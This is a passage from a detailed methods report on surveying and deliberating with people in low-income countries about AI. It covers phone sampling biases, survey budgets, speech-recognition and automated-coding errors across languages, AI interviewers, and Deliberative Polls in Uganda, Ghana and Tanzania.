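| Phone owners | +50.6, then +22.7 | +51.8, then +26.2 | +15.0, then +6.0 | +31.7, then +18.5 |
| Aged 15 to 24 | −22.7, then −12.4 | −26.9, then −19.3 | −25.6, then −10.0 | −30.0, then −20.5 |
| Women | −14.2, then −14.6 | −14.3, then +3.5 | −24.3, then −6.8 | −3.5, then +3.9 |

Weighting removed about half of the surplus of household heads in Ethiopia and at least three-quarters elsewhere. It did not reduce the shortage of women in the Ethiopian sample. Phone owners still made up 53% of that sample after weighting, compared with 31% of adults. The researchers used these same traits to build the weights, so estimates of people's opinions could be further off.

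Brubaker and colleagues recommend choosing the respondent at random within each household. When interviewers in Malawi instead called each household's numbers in random order, 79% of respondents were still household heads, because heads own more of the phones and other members passed the phone to them. In about a third of the interviews, someone other than the respondent picked up. Gourlay and colleagues report that better selection can reduce the bias but makes interviews longer and the logistics harder.

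### Shared phones and women's access

More people can use a phone than own one, so phone interviews can also reach people who share a phone. But sharing complicates sampling, as does owning several SIM cards. Collins and colleagues cite ITU figures that Kenya had 123 SIM cards per 100 people in 2021, although only 47% of people owned a mobile phone in 2019.

With random digit dialling, the interviewer can ask how many adults use the phone and pick one of them at random, for instance the one whose birthday comes next. If every number is equally likely to come up, a person's chance of selection is proportional to:

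Chance of selection ∝ sum, over all the numbers a person uses, of 1 / (adults who use that number)

Analysts weight each person by the inverse of their chance of being selected. Compared with someone who has one unshared number, a woman who shares one number with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be selected, and a man with two numbers of his own is twice as likely, so her answers should count eight times as much as his. Analysts usually cap such large weights, which leaves some of the bias from unequal chances of selection in place.

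Women are about 8% less likely than men to own a mobile phone, according to a survey of 15 low- and middle-income countries cited by Collins and colleagues, but the gap between women and men in phone samples is often much larger. Some women probably don't answer calls from strangers. Lau and colleagues suggest this as one reason text messages reached slightly more women than calls did, since people can see what a text is about before they respond.

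A woman who borrows her husband's phone may have to ask his permission to talk, and he may stay to listen. The interviewer can ask whether she can speak freely and let her choose the time of the call. On sensitive subjects such as police cameras, the interviewer can number the possible answers so that she only has to say "one" or "two", which reveals less to anyone nearby.

### How representative the UNDP survey is

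For its AI survey, UNDP had the survey firm GeoPoll interview about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries. UNDP says the data are nationally representative, but its methodology note only partly supports this.

GeoPoll used random digit dialling "in some cases", so in others it presumably called people from existing lists. The note doesn't identify those countries, describe the lists, give response rates or mention weighting. In Germany and the United States, UNDP used web panels recruited by probability sampling, so these two online samples may have a firmer statistical basis than some of the phone samples.

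GeoPoll balanced the samples with quotas for age, gender and education, but the UNDP note mentions none for rural residence, language or income. Education quotas can be hard to fill by phone if they include a separate category for people with no schooling. In Nigeria, 39% of adults in the 2013 household survey had no schooling, compared with 5% of Lau and colleagues' live phone sample. At that 5% rate, interviewers would need about 7,800 willing participants to find 390 people with no schooling for a sample of 1,000. A firm can avoid most of that work by using a broad category such as "primary school or less", which it can fill with people who finished primary school. The note doesn't list the education categories GeoPoll used.

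UNDP also describes the survey as representing 63% of the world's population. That is roughly the combined population of the 21 countries, including people without phones. None of the 21 was in the World Bank's low-income group at the time, so the survey provides little evidence about the countries where phone ownership is lowest. Unless UNDP weighted the countries by population, an average across all 21,214 participants would give Comoros, with fewer than a million people, the same influence as China.

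"A phone survey with quotas for age, gender and education" would be a more accurate description. The usual margin of error of 3 points for 1,000 people is best treated as a minimum.

### A budget for 1,000 interviews in three languages

If organisers wanted 1,000 live interviews in Nigeria, in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and got the same response rates as Lau and colleagues, they would have to dial about 9,800 numbers. About 17% of those numbers would reach someone who agreed to talk, 67% of those people would complete the screening questions, and 89% of those who did would finish the interview.

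If they take languages as they come, only about 130 interviews will be in Hausa. To get 350, which matches Afrobarometer's share, they have to keep dialling after the English quota is full:

350 / (0.13 × 0.102) ≈ 26,300 numbers

The budget assumes three one-minute call attempts per number, four minutes of greeting and screening for everyone who agrees to talk, 20 minutes for each completed interview and ten minutes for each of about 120 unfinished ones. Interviewers are paid for a quarter more time than these calls take. The prices are illustrative, and organisers should replace them with a local firm's quote.

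| | Languages as they come | 350 interviews in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialled | 9,800 | 26,300 |
| People who agree to talk | 1,670 | 4,470 |
| Interviewer hours | 1,193 | 2,458 |
| Interviewers and supervisors, $6 an hour | $7,160 | $14,750 |
| Call charges, 3 cents a minute | $840 | $1,170 |
| Airtime payments, $1 each | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Translating and testing two languages | $3,000 | $3,000 |
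| Set-up, training, management and checks | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $25,920 |
| Cost per completed interview | $18 | $26 |

Each of the 220 extra Hausa interviews adds $36 to the total cost. The organisers could instead keep the cheaper sample and weight its 130 Hausa interviews to count for 35% of the total. The design effect would be about 1.43 and the effective sample size 700, so each effective interview would cost about $26, the same as in the more expensive design. Neither design has a clear advantage if the organisers want only a national figure. If they also want to report what Hausa speakers think, the extra interviews reduce the margin of error for that group from about 9 points to 5.

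Using phone numbers from an existing household survey would greatly reduce the number of calls needed. The World Bank's phone survey in Nigeria completed interviews with 65% of the households it called, so 1,000 interviews would require calling about 1,540 households. At the same prices, this saves roughly $3 per interview, provided somebody has already paid for the household survey and its participants have agreed to further calls.

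### Questions that don't work over the phone

An ordinary phone call carries only sound, so organisers can't show participants images, chatbot screens or a row of answer options. Ranking four long replies, as OpenAI's participants did, is also impractical. So is choosing between two hypothetical regulations with more than two or three features each, a task based on Lundgren and Tallberg's study.

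The question about Amina's feverish child has 64 words and takes about half a minute to read aloud, which is close to the longest that a phone interview can comfortably include. The interviewer can't use a cup and a spoon to stand for the two replies, so has to call them "the first answer" and "the second answer". GeoPoll's *CATI and SMS in Sub Saharan Africa* gives a limit of 160 characters for a text message question and its answer options together, and this question would need about 310.

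Lau and colleagues report that researchers rarely ask more than 20 or 30 questions by interactive voice response (IVR) or text. In a 20-minute live call, greeting, consent and background questions might take five minutes, which leaves time for about 15 short scenarios at a minute each. Organisers with 60 scenarios can give each person 15 at random. With 1,000 participants, each scenario gets about 250 answers and a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. That is enough to find a clear majority, but usually too imprecise to compare language groups on a single scenario.

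## Using speech recognition and AI interviewers

Phone interviewers can quickly note which of two answers a person prefers. If organisers also want people's reasons in their own words, they have to turn many hours of speech into percentages. Software can now do this and conduct the interviews, but it makes far more mistakes in some languages than in others.

### From a spoken answer to a percentage

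Organisers record an answer, transcribe it, translate the transcript into a language the analysts read, and sort it into categories such as "worried about losing work". Researchers call this last step coding. Each step can distort the result in its own way:

| Step | Example of an error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Traffic drowns out the answer | People who live or work in noisy places count for less |
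| Transcription | The software drops the "not" from "I do not trust it" | A critic becomes a supporter |
| Translation | A word for casual day labour becomes "employment" | A specific worry disappears into a general one |
| Coding | The software files "it will make us lazy" under job losses | One category grows at the expense of another |

Small losses in transcription, translation and coding can add up to a false difference between language groups. Suppose 20% of participants in each of two groups mention losing work. If each step preserves 90% of those mentions in one language, about 73% remain after all three, and the organisers would report 14.6%. If each step preserves 98% in the other language, they would report 18.8%, a gap of about 4 points between groups that mentioned losing work equally often. Coding can also add mentions that nobody made, which raises the figure.

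### What went wrong in the Philippines

The OpenAI-funded Rappler team struggled to transcribe some major languages in its 2023 focus groups, so leaving out a few small languages would not have avoided the problem. OpenAI attributes the difficulty to known differences in how well readily available tools, such as its own speech recognition model Whisper, work across languages, but gives no error rates.

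Developers usually measure these differences with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a human one and calculate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the human transcript

The word error rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), the large version of Whisper scored 121% on Bambara, a language of Mali. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters. It is usually much lower, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong in the word error rate.

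Neither rate measures how much of the meaning is preserved. If someone says "I do not want a computer to decide that" and the software drops "not", the word error rate is 11%, but the transcript means the opposite of what the person said. If the software instead writes "I do not want computer decided that", the word error rate is 33%, but a reader would still understand it.

### How accurate speech recognition is now

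Speech recognition has improved a great deal since the Rappler team's focus groups. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Meta model that covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system supported. On 81 languages that Whisper also covers, its average character error rate was 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper.

In one analysis of 1,570 languages, Meta's model got at most one character in ten wrong in 78% of them. The share was 81% for the Austronesian family, which includes the three Philippine languages. The model met this standard in about 95% of languages with at least ten hours of transcribed training recordings, but in only 36% of those with less.

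Accuracy will probably be lower in organisers' interviews, because the figures by language rest largely on a collection of religious readings, and people speak more clearly when they read aloud than when they work out an opinion. Even with only one wrong character in ten, about 41% of five-letter words would contain an error if the errors fell at random. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.

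Keren and colleagues also tested a version of the model on different kinds of recording. Its character error rate was 2.5% on the religious readings, 13.4% on their own more natural recordings and 19.3% on Babel, a collection of mostly phone conversations. The collections cover different languages, so the phone line doesn't explain the whole difference.

The clearest evidence on spontaneous speech comes from *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. Meta's largest model had an average word error rate of 52%, ranging from 22% in Malagasy to 85% in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. All 19 languages were in its training data, so a model's list of supported languages is weak evidence of how well it transcribes them. After further training on similar recordings, the best model's average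 error rate was 31.5%, but its rate in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, was still 69%.

The effect of spontaneous speech on accuracy also varies by language. Meta's model had a word error rate of 12% for Lingala read aloud and 35% for spontaneous Lingala. In Luganda, it did better on spontaneous speech, with an error rate of 32% compared with 42% for speech read aloud.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compared models on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. It used a faster version of Meta's model that is generally less accurate than the version used in *WaxalNet*.

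| Language | Meta's Omnilingual | Google's Gemini 3 Flash | Intron's Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Kinyarwanda | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Yoruba | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Hausa | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| Igbo | 46% | 43% | 29% |
| Fula | 56% | 73% | 35% |
| Average of 14 languages | 32% | 32% | 24% |

Awobade and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They also removed faulty recordings from much of the test data, finding them by listening to clips on which their best model did unusually badly. Someone else should check Sahara-v2's lead before an organiser relies on it.

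Even the best model in the table gets more than a quarter of the words wrong in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which is discouraging for a consultation in Nigeria. Conversations about AI may be even harder to transcribe, because they contain unusual words and product names. Sahara-v2's error rate was 25% on sentences about telecommunications and 23% on those containing a name, compared with 16% on general ones, although the topic labels behind these figures are unreliable.

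Organisers can improve the transcripts somewhat. Telling Meta's model which language a recording is in prevents it from writing the answer in the wrong language or script. If the language is missing from the model's training data, organisers can give it ten recordings with correct transcripts. In a test on 32 such languages, the average character error rate was 14% with these examples, compared with 26% for the best model without examples.

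### How an AI interviewer works

An AI interviewer combines the fixed questions of a survey with the follow-ups of a conversation. The best-documented example is Anthropic Interviewer, which uses the company's Claude model. According to Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, a study has three stages:

1. **Planning.** Researchers give Claude their goals, hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafts the questions and an order for the conversation, and the researchers edit them.
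2. **Interviewing.** Claude asks the planned questions in a written chat of about 10 to 15 minutes and makes up follow-ups in response to each answer.
3. **Analysis.** Claude summarises the transcripts, picks out quotations and counts themes, and researchers check and interpret the results.

Anthropic also used Claude to code the answers from its 81,000 interviews with Claude users. Claude put each person's hope for AI into a single category but could put their concerns into several. People raised 2.3 concerns on average.

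Follow-up questions can change which category a person is placed in. Many participants first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. If Claude asks weaker follow-up questions in some languages, more speakers of those languages may stay in the work category, and analysts could mistake this for a cultural difference.

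These interviews were in writing, so they avoided speech recognition but excluded people who can't read. In a spoken interview, the software transcribes each answer before choosing the next question. If it transcribes a farmer's "cattle" as "battle", the next question may be about war instead of livestock. Analysts can later correct the transcript from the recording, but they won't have the farmer's answer to the question the software should have asked.

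### AI interviews by phone

An AI interviewer could explain a question that a recorded phone survey can only repeat. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites an older comparison in which 24% of people broke off a recorded interview and 2% broke off an interview with a human. In the paper's own study, an AI interviewer phoned members of a representative panel of American adults with a 123-question survey.

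*Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports early results from health surveys in which participants said the AI interviewer understood them well and made few mistakes. The paper suggests the method could work in other countries because language models are fluent in many languages. But fluency in written Hausa is of limited use when speech recognition gets a quarter of the words wrong. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, says some people may be more open when speaking than when filling in a web form, though they may also round numbers more.

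These results are weak evidence about low-income countries. Members of an American survey panel have already agreed to take surveys. *AI Telephone Surveying* also mentions a trial in Peru, but the participants were college students. Neither group resembles the Nigerians whom phone surveys tend to miss, such as older villagers with no schooling.

Organisers could run their own trial by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer before the first call. They should compare how many people finish, how they answer the closed questions, and how much each usable interview costs. With 400 completed interviews in each group, the margin of error on a difference in answers is about 7 percentage points.

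Using an AI interviewer could save only part of the cost of a phone survey. In the $18,000 budget for 1,000 phone interviews in Nigeria, interviewers and supervisors cost $7,160, or 40% of the total. With an AI interviewer, the budget would still have to cover call charges, airtime payments, translation and most of the set-up costs, plus the software and people to check it in each language.

### When coding is less accurate in one language

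Automatic coding can make two groups with the same views appear to differ. Suppose organisers interview 1,000 people in each of two languages, and 20% of each group mention worrying about losing work. The software codes 95% of answers correctly in language A and 75% in language B. In each language, it is equally accurate for people who mention the worry and people who don't. It would then record the worry for about 230 people in language A and 350 in language B.

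In language A, the system finds 95% of the participants who mention worrying about their jobs, or 19% of all participants. It also wrongly marks 5% of everyone else, or another 4%, so the reported share is 23%. In language B, it correctly marks 15% of all participants and wrongly marks another 20%, so the reported share is 35%. From these figures, the organisers would announce that speakers of language B worry much more about their jobs.

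To correct this, speakers of each language can code a random 200 of the 1,000 answers by hand. Let R be the share of all answers that the software marked. Among the hand-coded answers, let a be the true share of mentions in those it marked, and b the true share in those it didn't mark. Then:

Corrected share = R × a + (1 − R) × b

In language B, the software would have marked about 70 of the 200 answers as mentioning job loss. Of those, 30 really mention it, as do 10 of the 130 unmarked answers. The corrected share is 0.35 × 30/70 + 0.65 × 10/130, or 20%.

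| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the software | 95% | 75% |
| Reported share | 23% | 35% |
| Corrected share, with margin of error | 20% ± 3.6 points | 20% ± 5.1 points |
| Share from the 200 hand-coded answers alone | 20% ± 5.5 points | 20% ± 5.5 points |

In language B, the software's coding of the other 800 answers adds hardly any precision beyond what the 200 coded by hand provide. In language A, it adds as much precision as coding about 280 more answers by hand.

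Organisers have to calculate the correction separately for each language. If they measured the software's accuracy only in language A and assumed that it was also 95% in language B, they would wrongly correct 35% to 33%. The hand-coders should also listen to the recordings rather than read the translated transcripts, or they will base their codes on the same mistakes as the software.

Accuracy of 75% is not an unrealistically low assumption. Awobade and colleagues had Gemini 3 label transcripts in African languages by topic, and people checked the labels in six of them. Only 42% of the labels were right, and Gemini had assigned 70% of the labels it should have. In general:

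Reported share = true share × share of correct labels found / share of assigned labels that are right

At those rates, a topic that 12% of people raised would appear to come up in 20% of answers. The same calculation gives 17% for Swahili and 21% for Sesotho. The rates are averages over several topics, so the error for any one topic could be larger or smaller.

For a different study, of conversations with Claude in April 2025, Anthropic refined Claude's instructions until it agreed with human coders more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible check, but overall agreement could exceed 80% even if agreement in one language were only 60%. An organiser who codes answers in 70 languages should publish the agreement rate for each language, or at least for each with enough answers to measure it.

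### When an AI product asks about AI

Using AI interviewers in a consultation on AI may influence the results. People who distrust AI may refuse to talk to it. If 30% of those invited are wary of AI and half of them refuse, while everyone else takes part, wary people make up only 18% of the participants. The interview may also affect people's answers, because a polite, attentive program shows AI favourably and some people may not want to criticise AI while talking to it.

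Anthropic acknowledges that its first 1,250 participants knew an AI system was asking about their use of AI, and that this could have changed their answers or their willingness to engage. It did not have humans interview a comparison group. Afterwards, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, but this doesn't rule out either effect, because they were crowdworkers who had agreed to take part, and people can enjoy an interview that influenced their answers.

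In the later study, Anthropic argued that the structure of the interview could not explain all its findings. People who mentioned a benefit of AI were more likely to mention the matching harm, at 1.6 to 3 times the expected rate. If the interview had created this link, Anthropic would have expected it to be about equally strong everywhere. This is a reasonable defence of the finding about mixed feelings, but it does not rule out that talking to Claude made everyone a little more positive, because the links could look much the same in that case.

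A randomised test would help to show how AI interviewers affect who takes part and what they say. Organisers could randomly assign people to a human or AI interviewer, with the same planned questions, and tell them which only after they agree to be interviewed about AI. They should then let people refuse, and count the refusals in each group. A difference in refusals would show who avoids the AI interviewer. A difference in answers among those who stay would show the combined effect of refusals and the interviewer's influence on answers. Asking two or three written questions before revealing the interviewer would help to separate these effects.

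Using the same company's model to code the answers adds another conflict of interest. Human coders, or at least another company's model, could code a sample with the identity of the commissioning company hidden.

### Which tasks need a speaker of the language

| Task | What current tools can do alone | What needs a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Asking fixed questions and recording key presses | The whole call | Approving the recorded questions beforehand |
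| Finding passages in long recordings | Rough transcripts in languages such as Swahili | Most of the work in languages such as Wolaytta |
| Publishing quotations | A first draft | Checking every quotation against the recording |
| Asking follow-up questions | Little, until a pilot has shown that they make sense | Reading or listening to pilot interviews |
| Reporting how many people raised a theme | A first set of codes | Hand-coding a random sample in every language |

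Before fieldwork, a speaker of the language can transcribe and code about 50 pilot answers and compare the results with the software's. This sample is large enough to identify a tool that gets half the words wrong, though too small to measure accuracy precisely.

Automation may not be worthwhile in a small consultation. A thousand half-minute answers are just over eight hours of audio, which one speaker of the language could listen to and code within a few days. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, at 10 to 15 minutes each, took participants between 13,000 and 20,000 hours. No small team could read all of them closely, so organisers at that scale have to code the interviews automatically and pay speakers of the language to check samples of the coding.

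## Interviewing and deliberating in person

Interviewers who visit people at home can include those who have no phone or can't read. Most of the extra cost is travel. Organisers can also bring participants together for a day or two, explain AI to them and let them discuss it before they answer. Most consultations that have done this with people who read little were on other subjects, such as floods, sanitation and natural gas.

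### Choosing homes and people

Many countries have no complete list of residents, so survey teams sample places first and people last. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, describe a survey of 2,001 Tanzanian adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They selected people in four steps:

1. They drew 20 districts at random, giving each a chance in proportion to its population.
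2. In each district they drew ten small areas, such as a hamlet or an urban block, in the same way.
3. In each area, interviewers chose ten households by following a "random walk", which is a set rule such as calling at every fifth home.
4. Software on the interviewer's device picked one adult at random from a list of the household's members.

These steps give every household the same chance. If the country has T households, a district has D and an area has C:

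Household's chance = (20 × D / T) × (10 × C / D) × (10 / C) = 2,000 / T

D and C cancel out, so a household in a large city is as likely to be in the sample as one in a small district. But an adult who lives with five other adults is one-sixth as likely to be chosen as someone who lives alone, so analysts should weight each answer by the number of adults in the household. Afrobarometer uses a similar design with eight interviews per area, and its interviewers alternate between interviewing men and women.

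Random sampling can go wrong at the last step, when interviewers choose one person from each household. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes two Ugandan districts where interviewers had to rely on the first person they met to list the household's members. Men made up 59% of the participants in Bududa and 66% of the 217 in Butaleja. Chance alone would rarely push the share in a sample of 217 above 57%, so some households probably left women off the list. Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking for everyone who slept there the night before, or by alternating between selecting men and women, as Afrobarometer does.

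A random walk also leaves interviewers some freedom to skip inconvenient homes, such as a house at the top of a hill. Supervisors can remove that freedom by marking the homes to visit on a map or satellite image beforehand.

### Matching languages and checking the work

Organisers can use census data to check which languages people speak in each area before sending a team. If nobody on the team speaks a participant's language, the supervisor should send another interviewer or record the interview as lost. Replacing the participant with a neighbour who speaks the majority language would hide the problem. Using a relative as interpreter lets the relative hear every answer.

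Interviewers should practise the whole questionnaire aloud in each language during training, because with only a written translation they have to improvise whenever someone asks what a word means. They should also practise repeating a question without explaining it in a way that suggests an answer.

Some interviewers make up interviews to avoid walking long distances. Supervisors can revisit one home in ten and ask whether anyone came, how long the visit lasted and a few of the original questions. If an interviewer has made up 10 of 50 interviews, revisiting five homes chosen at random gives a 69% chance of catching at least one of the fakes. Location and time records from the interviewer's device are also a cheap check.

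### How clustering lowers the effective sample size

Interviewing ten people in one village saves travel, but neighbours tend to give similar answers because they share a school, a language and a mobile signal. The tenth interview therefore adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the similarity with a number, ρ, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in an area gives the same answer. With b people per area:

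Design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.05 and b is 10, the design effect is 1.45, and 1,000 interviews give the same precision as a simple random sample of 690.

In the Tanzanian survey, each participant shared an area with nine others and a district with 90 more. If ρ is 0.05 for people in the same area and 0.02 for people in different areas of the same district, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.02, or 3.25. The 2,001 interviews would then have an effective sample size of about 620 and a margin of error of 4 points instead of 2. Sandefur and colleagues allow for similarity within areas but not within districts. This suits their experiment, in which they randomised by area, but a national percentage from the same data would be less precise than their method implies.

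Similarity between neighbours is probably high for questions about AI. If a hamlet has no mobile signal, for example, nearly everyone in it will be offline. Hadfield's effective sample sizes for large surveys account for weighting but not for clustering, so this similarity would reduce them. With eight interviews per area and a ρ of 0.05, his figure of 16,152 for Afrobarometer's ninth round would fall to about 12,000.

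Results for small language groups are the most easily skewed by where the interviews take place. Afrobarometer's 40 interviews in Igbo could have come from as few as five areas, in which case one unusual village would account for a fifth of the answers.

### What a home interview costs

The cost per interview depends mainly on how many places a team has to visit. Suppose reaching an area costs $150, including the vehicle, fuel, driver, supervisor and local permissions, and each interview there costs $15. These prices are illustrative, and organisers should replace them with local quotes. For 1,000 interviews:

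| People per area | Areas | Fieldwork cost | Cost per effective interview if ρ = 0.05 | Cost per effective interview if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | $45,000 | $54 | $81 |
| 10 | 100 | $30,000 | $44 | $84 |
| 20 | 50 | $22,500 | $44 | $108 |
| 40 | 25 | $18,750 | $55 | $165 |

The cheapest design on paper, with 40 people per area, is a bad buy in both cases. Organisers can estimate the best number with a standard formula:

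People per area = √(cost of reaching an area / cost of an interview × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

This gives about 14 people if ρ is 0.05 and six if it is 0.2, so eight to ten per area is a reasonable choice when nobody knows ρ in advance.

The ten-person design costs $39,000, or $39 per interview, once it includes the $9,000 for translation, set-up and management from the phone budget. Phone interviews cost $18 to $26 each. Bad roads and long distances raise the cost of reaching an area, as does a second language if it means sending another team. Return visits are also expensive, because going back for a participant who was out in the fields can take the team another half day. Teams that skip return visits will interview too many people who stay at home.

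The extra money spent on meeting people in person is most useful where few people own phones, because organisers can't reach people without one by making more calls. In a country where almost everyone has a phone, the money would usually be better spent on more calls.

### People whom household surveys miss

Survey firms do not send interviewers to dangerous areas. The Gallup World Poll, for instance, leaves out places that are unsafe for its staff. If 5% of a country's people live in such areas and their answers differ from everyone else's by 20 points, excluding them changes the national result by only one point. But those people may have strong reasons to care about military or police use of AI, and the national average would not show their views. Organisers should publish the share of the population they excluded and name the areas.

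Household samples also tend to miss nomads, people in refugee camps, hospitals and prisons, and workers who sleep where they work. They easily miss newcomers to fast-growing cities too, because they depend on an old census. The population of Tamale, in northern Ghana, grew by 26% in a decade, so a list from the start of that decade would be a poor guide to where people lived by its end.

### Deliberation without reading

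In a deliberation, participants learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. Most deliberations take place in rich countries, as Chen (2021) points out in a study of one held in Ghana. Written briefing papers are standard in those countries, but they are a problem where many participants can't read them.

Several African events have used Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin at Stanford University. Interviewers first question a random sample of people at home. The participants then gather for two days, hear the arguments for and against each proposal, and discuss them in groups of about 15 with a moderator. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, participants answer the interview questions again in private. They never vote or try to reach a consensus, so they can record a different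 opinion without having to disagree with the group in public.

In Uganda and Ghana, organisers replaced the briefing papers with films and conducted the questionnaires as spoken interviews. In Ghana, the moderators were graduate students who knew the local language. A film works for people who can't read, but they can't look back at it during the discussion, so moderators need to repeat the main arguments on each side. If organisers want transcripts, they should plan for people to check them, because speech recognition performs poorly when several people talk at once.

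Deliberation in a country with several major languages requires either separate groups or interpreters. In a 90-minute discussion, 15 people can speak for six minutes each. If an interpreter repeats every contribution in a second language after the speaker finishes, each person gets three minutes. Grouping people by language avoids this loss and lets them argue in the language they think in. But the groups don't hear from each other, which matters where language follows ethnicity or region. Organisers can keep the small groups separate and interpret only the sessions with experts. Simultaneous interpretation is an expensive alternative, which a Europe-wide sample once used to deliberate in 22 languages in Brussels.

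### The Deliberative Polls in Uganda and Ghana

The Ugandan polls were about resettlement, land and population growth in Bududa and Butaleja, two farming districts with frequent floods and rock slides. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar poll on sanitation and food, held in Tamale in January 2015.

| | Bududa, Uganda | Butaleja, Uganda | Tamale, Ghana |
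|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed first | 210 | 232 | 243 |
| People who took part in both days | 201 | 217 | 208 |
| Primary schooling or none | 68% | 65% | Low literacy, no figure in the main text |
| Proposals to rate from 0 to 10 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Ratings that changed, at the usual 5% level | 10 | 9 | 27 |

The last row is based on the p-values in the published tables. Fishkin and colleagues instead count 11 changes in each Ugandan district, and Chirawurah and colleagues count 28 in Ghana, because they include some results that narrowly miss the threshold. In Butaleja, Fishkin and colleagues also include a question on roads and bridges that was not one of the 36 proposals. With 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two significant changes.

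Attendance was very high for a two-day event. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to the support of local leaders, the importance of the topic, and payments of about $7 a day plus transport. Organizers of an AI consultation could copy the payments and the work with local leaders, but they would have difficulty finding a topic as pressing as landslides.

Some of the changes in opinion make practical sense. In Butaleja, the share who thought it important to send flood warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think people had considered how often their phones had no power or signal. Support for making communities clear silt from riverbeds also fell in Butaleja, from 55% to 42%, as participants realised how much machinery the work needed. In Bududa, support for the same proposal rose from 52% to 64%. The two communities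 are near each other and answered the same questionnaire, so an organiser who had visited only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the region.

The Ghanaian results are harder to interpret. After two days, average ratings had risen for 39 of the 40 proposals. The other, a mobile phone service for farmers, fell very slightly. Participants may have found good reasons to support nearly every proposal, since the advisory committee had chosen sensible ones. They may also have felt more generous after two days as guests, or used the scale differently the second time. There was no control group to rule these explanations out. Small shifts on a scale from 0 to 10 are also weak evidence, given how much trouble people in the Nepalese pain study had with such a scale.

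A question that forced a choice was more informative. Organisers asked people in Tamale whether farmers should grow as many vegetables as possible, even with waste water from toilets, or use only clean water and grow fewer. Support for clean water rose from 9.0 to 9.5 out of 10. One participant argued that the money saved by using dirty water would be spent on treating the diseases the water caused.

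Participants also learned a little. Their average score on five multiple-choice factual questions rose from 25% to 38%. Someone guessing among four or five answers would score 20% to 25%.

### The Tanzanian gas experiment

The Tanzanian study had a control group, so it provides much better evidence. After the first interviews, the researchers showed a 30-minute film about the gas to 702 people in half of the 200 areas. They invited 401 of them to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015 and paid for their travel and accommodation. Of those invited, 370 came. Everyone in the original survey had received a free mobile phone, which allowed the team to interview 93% of them again a few weeks later.

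The table shows, in standard deviations, how far opinions moved compared with those of the control group. Most figures have a margin of error between 0.1 and 0.16.

| Outcome | Film only | Film and invitation to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for selling the gas abroad | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying it out to citizens in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
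| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

(The paper's text gives 0.3 for social services, which doesn't match its own table.)

The film taught people some facts but did not change their views, whereas the event changed several of those views. This suggests that organisers who show a carefully balanced short film about AI before asking for opinions may inform people without pushing them in one direction. It also suggests that a film is a poor substitute for deliberation.

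Sandefur and colleagues go too far in concluding that deliberation itself, rather than information, caused the changes. People at the event questioned experts as well as talking to one another, and their knowledge rose more than twice as much as that of people who only saw the film, so some of the change could have come from better information. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group that listened to the experts but held no discussions.

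Poorer and less knowledgeable participants changed their views about as much as others did on most subjects. The researchers did not test education separately, though schooling was part of their measure of wealth. But the effect of deliberation on support for transparency was 0.4 standard deviations higher among men than among women. The average effect was a rise of 0.14, so if the two sexes were equally represented, men's support rose by about 0.34 and women's fell slightly.

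### Whether educated participants dominated

People who read little may defer to those who speak confidently. Fishkin, Chirawurah and their colleagues tested for this by measuring how often a group's average opinion moved towards the starting position of its more educated members. If those members had no special influence, this should happen about half the time. It happened 54% of the time in Tamale, 42% in Butaleja and 24% in Bududa.

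Fishkin and colleagues take the low Ugandan figures as evidence against domination, but 24% is so far below half that it needs explaining. The more educated people in Bududa may have begun with lower ratings. Most of the significant changes there were increases, so groups would then have moved away from those people's ratings even if nobody had rejected their arguments. Likewise, if more educated people did dominate, other changes could offset their influence and leave the figure near half.

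The Tanzanian test is stronger because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Some groups happened to include educated people who favoured cash payments and others did not, so the researchers could see whether these people affected the views of the rest of their group. They found no significant effect from educated, rich or male members. But the margins of error are wide. For cash payments, the data are compatible with anything from a small shift away from the educated members' views to a shift of about a third of the way towards them.

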